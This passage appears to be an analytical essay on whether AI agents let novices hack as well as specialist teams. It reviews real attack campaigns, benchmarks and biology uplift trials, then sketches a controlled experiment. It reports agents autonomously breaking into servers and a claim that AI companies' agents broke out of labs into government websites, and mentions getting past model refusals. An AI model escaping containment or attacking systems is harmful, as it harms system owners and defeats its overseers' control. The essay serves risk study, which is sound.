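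Published cases also overrepresent successful attacks. A beginner who spends a weekend arguing with a chatbot and gets nowhere leaves nothing for a security company to write up. A published case would look the same whether one in a thousand beginners got in or half of them did. The claim that AI makes unskilled people dangerous depends on that rate, which can't be calculated from successful attacks alone. The October case is more useful here because the dashboards also listed failures. About 8 percent of the attempted sites were compromised, but that is the rate for one operator's agents, not for beginners.

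AI companies see attackers whom outside researchers miss, even careful ones, because customers can't hide their prompts from the company that processes them. One catalogue of threat research lists Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 with 37 labelled groups, which suggests that Anthropic tracks far more misuse than the well-known cases, although some of the 37 may not be hackers. But a company sees only its own customers, so it misses anyone who runs a downloaded model such as DeepSeek's.

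The cases are decent evidence of what AI can do, because carelessness with a server has no obvious connection with whether an AI can write a working exploit. The bias makes them much weaker evidence of who typically uses AI.

### What controlled tests measure

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers choose the participants and count the failures. But many security experiments test an AI on its own. Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, connected GPT-4o to Bandit, an online game that teaches beginners basic hacking. The model failed some levels. It did best on tasks that needed a single step, such as finding a file or decoding text, and often gave the right command at once, faster than a person could.

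Bakker and Hastings concluded that such models could lower the expertise barrier for attackers. That inference is reasonable, but the participant was a model, not a novice. A beginner might trust a wrong answer or stop too early, and an expert might have got more out of the same model. The speed suggests that attackers might get through simple tasks faster, but the game is much easier than any real network.

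Simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, are closer to the attack in Mexico because the AI has to find machines, break into one, gain higher privileges and move on to others. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, a collection of tests published in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model called alias1 each succeeded on 50 percent of the cyber range challenges. Alias1's predecessor, alias0, succeeded on 30 percent.

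This kind of test bears on skill substitution even though it doesn't compare people. If an AI can take over a network alone, it hardly matters how much its user knows. By that reasoning, two months before the Mexican campaign began, a complete beginner with Claude could have expected to succeed on about half of these networks, provided they could set up the tools and get past the refusals. A skilled user might have made a difference on the other half. But success rates on real networks could be much lower, except perhaps on badly neglected ones, because ranges are built to be solvable and usually have no staff who might notice an intruder.

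Both people and AI take part in hacking competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden text. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) examines how language models have affected these contests, using case studies of three types of challenge, observation of players, and interviews. These methods can show how competitors use AI and whether the contests are still fair, but not how much AI improves a beginner's performance, because nobody randomly assigned players to compete with or without it.

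Biology has better designs for measuring whether AI can substitute for skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a randomised trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, half with access to language models and half with only the internet. The internet-only group is important because a hacker without Claude would still have search engines and published manuals. Comparing against that group avoids crediting AI with what novices could have found by searching.

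*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares how experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and the AI alone perform on computer-based tasks. Including the AI alone lets researchers see whether the novice improves the result or even makes it worse. The designs of both trials transfer well to hacking, but their findings wouldn't transfer directly, because a language model can't handle a pipette, whereas an agent can run an exploit itself.

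### Newer models

Any limits that researchers saw in the Mexican breach are limits of older models. GPT-4.1 was already about eight months old when the operator first used it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since. Attackers do switch to newer models. According to The DFIR Report, by April 2026 the Bissa operator's settings named Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the model that scored 50 percent in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*.

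The most visible change is that people direct the agents less. The operator in Mexico typed 1,088 prompts for nine agencies, or about 120 for each. In the October campaign, the agents worked on a site for most of a day from one short set of instructions. Part of the difference comes from Cairn and easier targets rather than from the models. But someone who types 120 prompts has many more chances to show skill, or a lack of it, than someone who types one.

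Agents have also become more persistent. In Mexico, the attacker gave up on some well-defended targets when the agent got stuck. In one of the October attacks, described in Claims Journal, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched digital records for related systems. They found a control panel and spotted a subtle fault in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was well beyond a beginner who runs other people's tools.

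The same story reports that major AI companies accidentally released agents that broke out of computer labs and into government websites. Nobody directed those attacks, so a hacker's skill cannot explain them.

The firewall attacker couldn't debug a failed exploit or change course when the plan failed, but the October agents did both. Someone with the same low-to-medium ability and a late-2026 agent would therefore probably get considerably further. Well-defended networks may still stop them, as most of the sites in the October campaign had done by the time Reuters counted.

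### An experiment that would test the claim

The direct test would be to give the same networks to novices with AI and to teams of specialists without it. The networks should resemble those of the Mexican agencies, with different databases, old Windows servers and something valuable to find. Each should have a neglected and a well-maintained version, because the case of the Monterrey water utility suggests that the answer depends on the defences. Some should have staff watching for intruders.

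The novices should be comfortable with computers but have no hacking experience, and a short practical exam should confirm this. The specialist team might have four members, covering programming, Windows networks, databases and web applications. They could use any existing hacking tool but no language model. Both sides would have the same number of days, and the researchers would record how much data each side found, how many machines it controlled, how soon the defenders noticed, and how many hours its people worked.

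That comparison alone could show that the headline is true or false without showing why. A few more groups would separate the explanations:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Novices with AI and novices with only the internet | Skill substitution |
| Lone specialists with AI and lone specialists without it | Throughput gain |
| Novices with AI and specialist teams without it | The headline claim |
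| Novices with AI and AI alone | What the novice contributes |

If the AI alone did as well as the novices, "one hacker" would be the wrong description, because the hacker would only have started the AI. If lone specialists with AI did better than everyone else, defenders should worry most about experienced criminals with more time for each victim.

Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose specialist teams break into 60 percent of the networks and novices with AI into 50 percent. Researchers would need about 385 attempts on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With ten networks per team, that would take at least 39 teams, or more than 150 specialists, and somewhat more in practice because attempts by the same team aren't independent. If the rates were 80 and 40 percent instead, about 20 attempts on each side would be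 enough.

The researchers' main test should use the public version of the model, with its guardrails, because the headline is about what a criminal can get out of that version. Some novices would give up when it refused to help, so an additional group should use a version without refusals to measure the model's knowledge.

There is perhaps a 65 percent chance that novices with a late-2026 agent would match a small specialist team on the neglected networks. The estimate is that high mainly because of the October campaign. On well-maintained networks with staff monitoring them, the specialists would probably still win, because they would know when to avoid activity that defenders could notice, and a novice would have trouble telling whether the agent was easy to detect.
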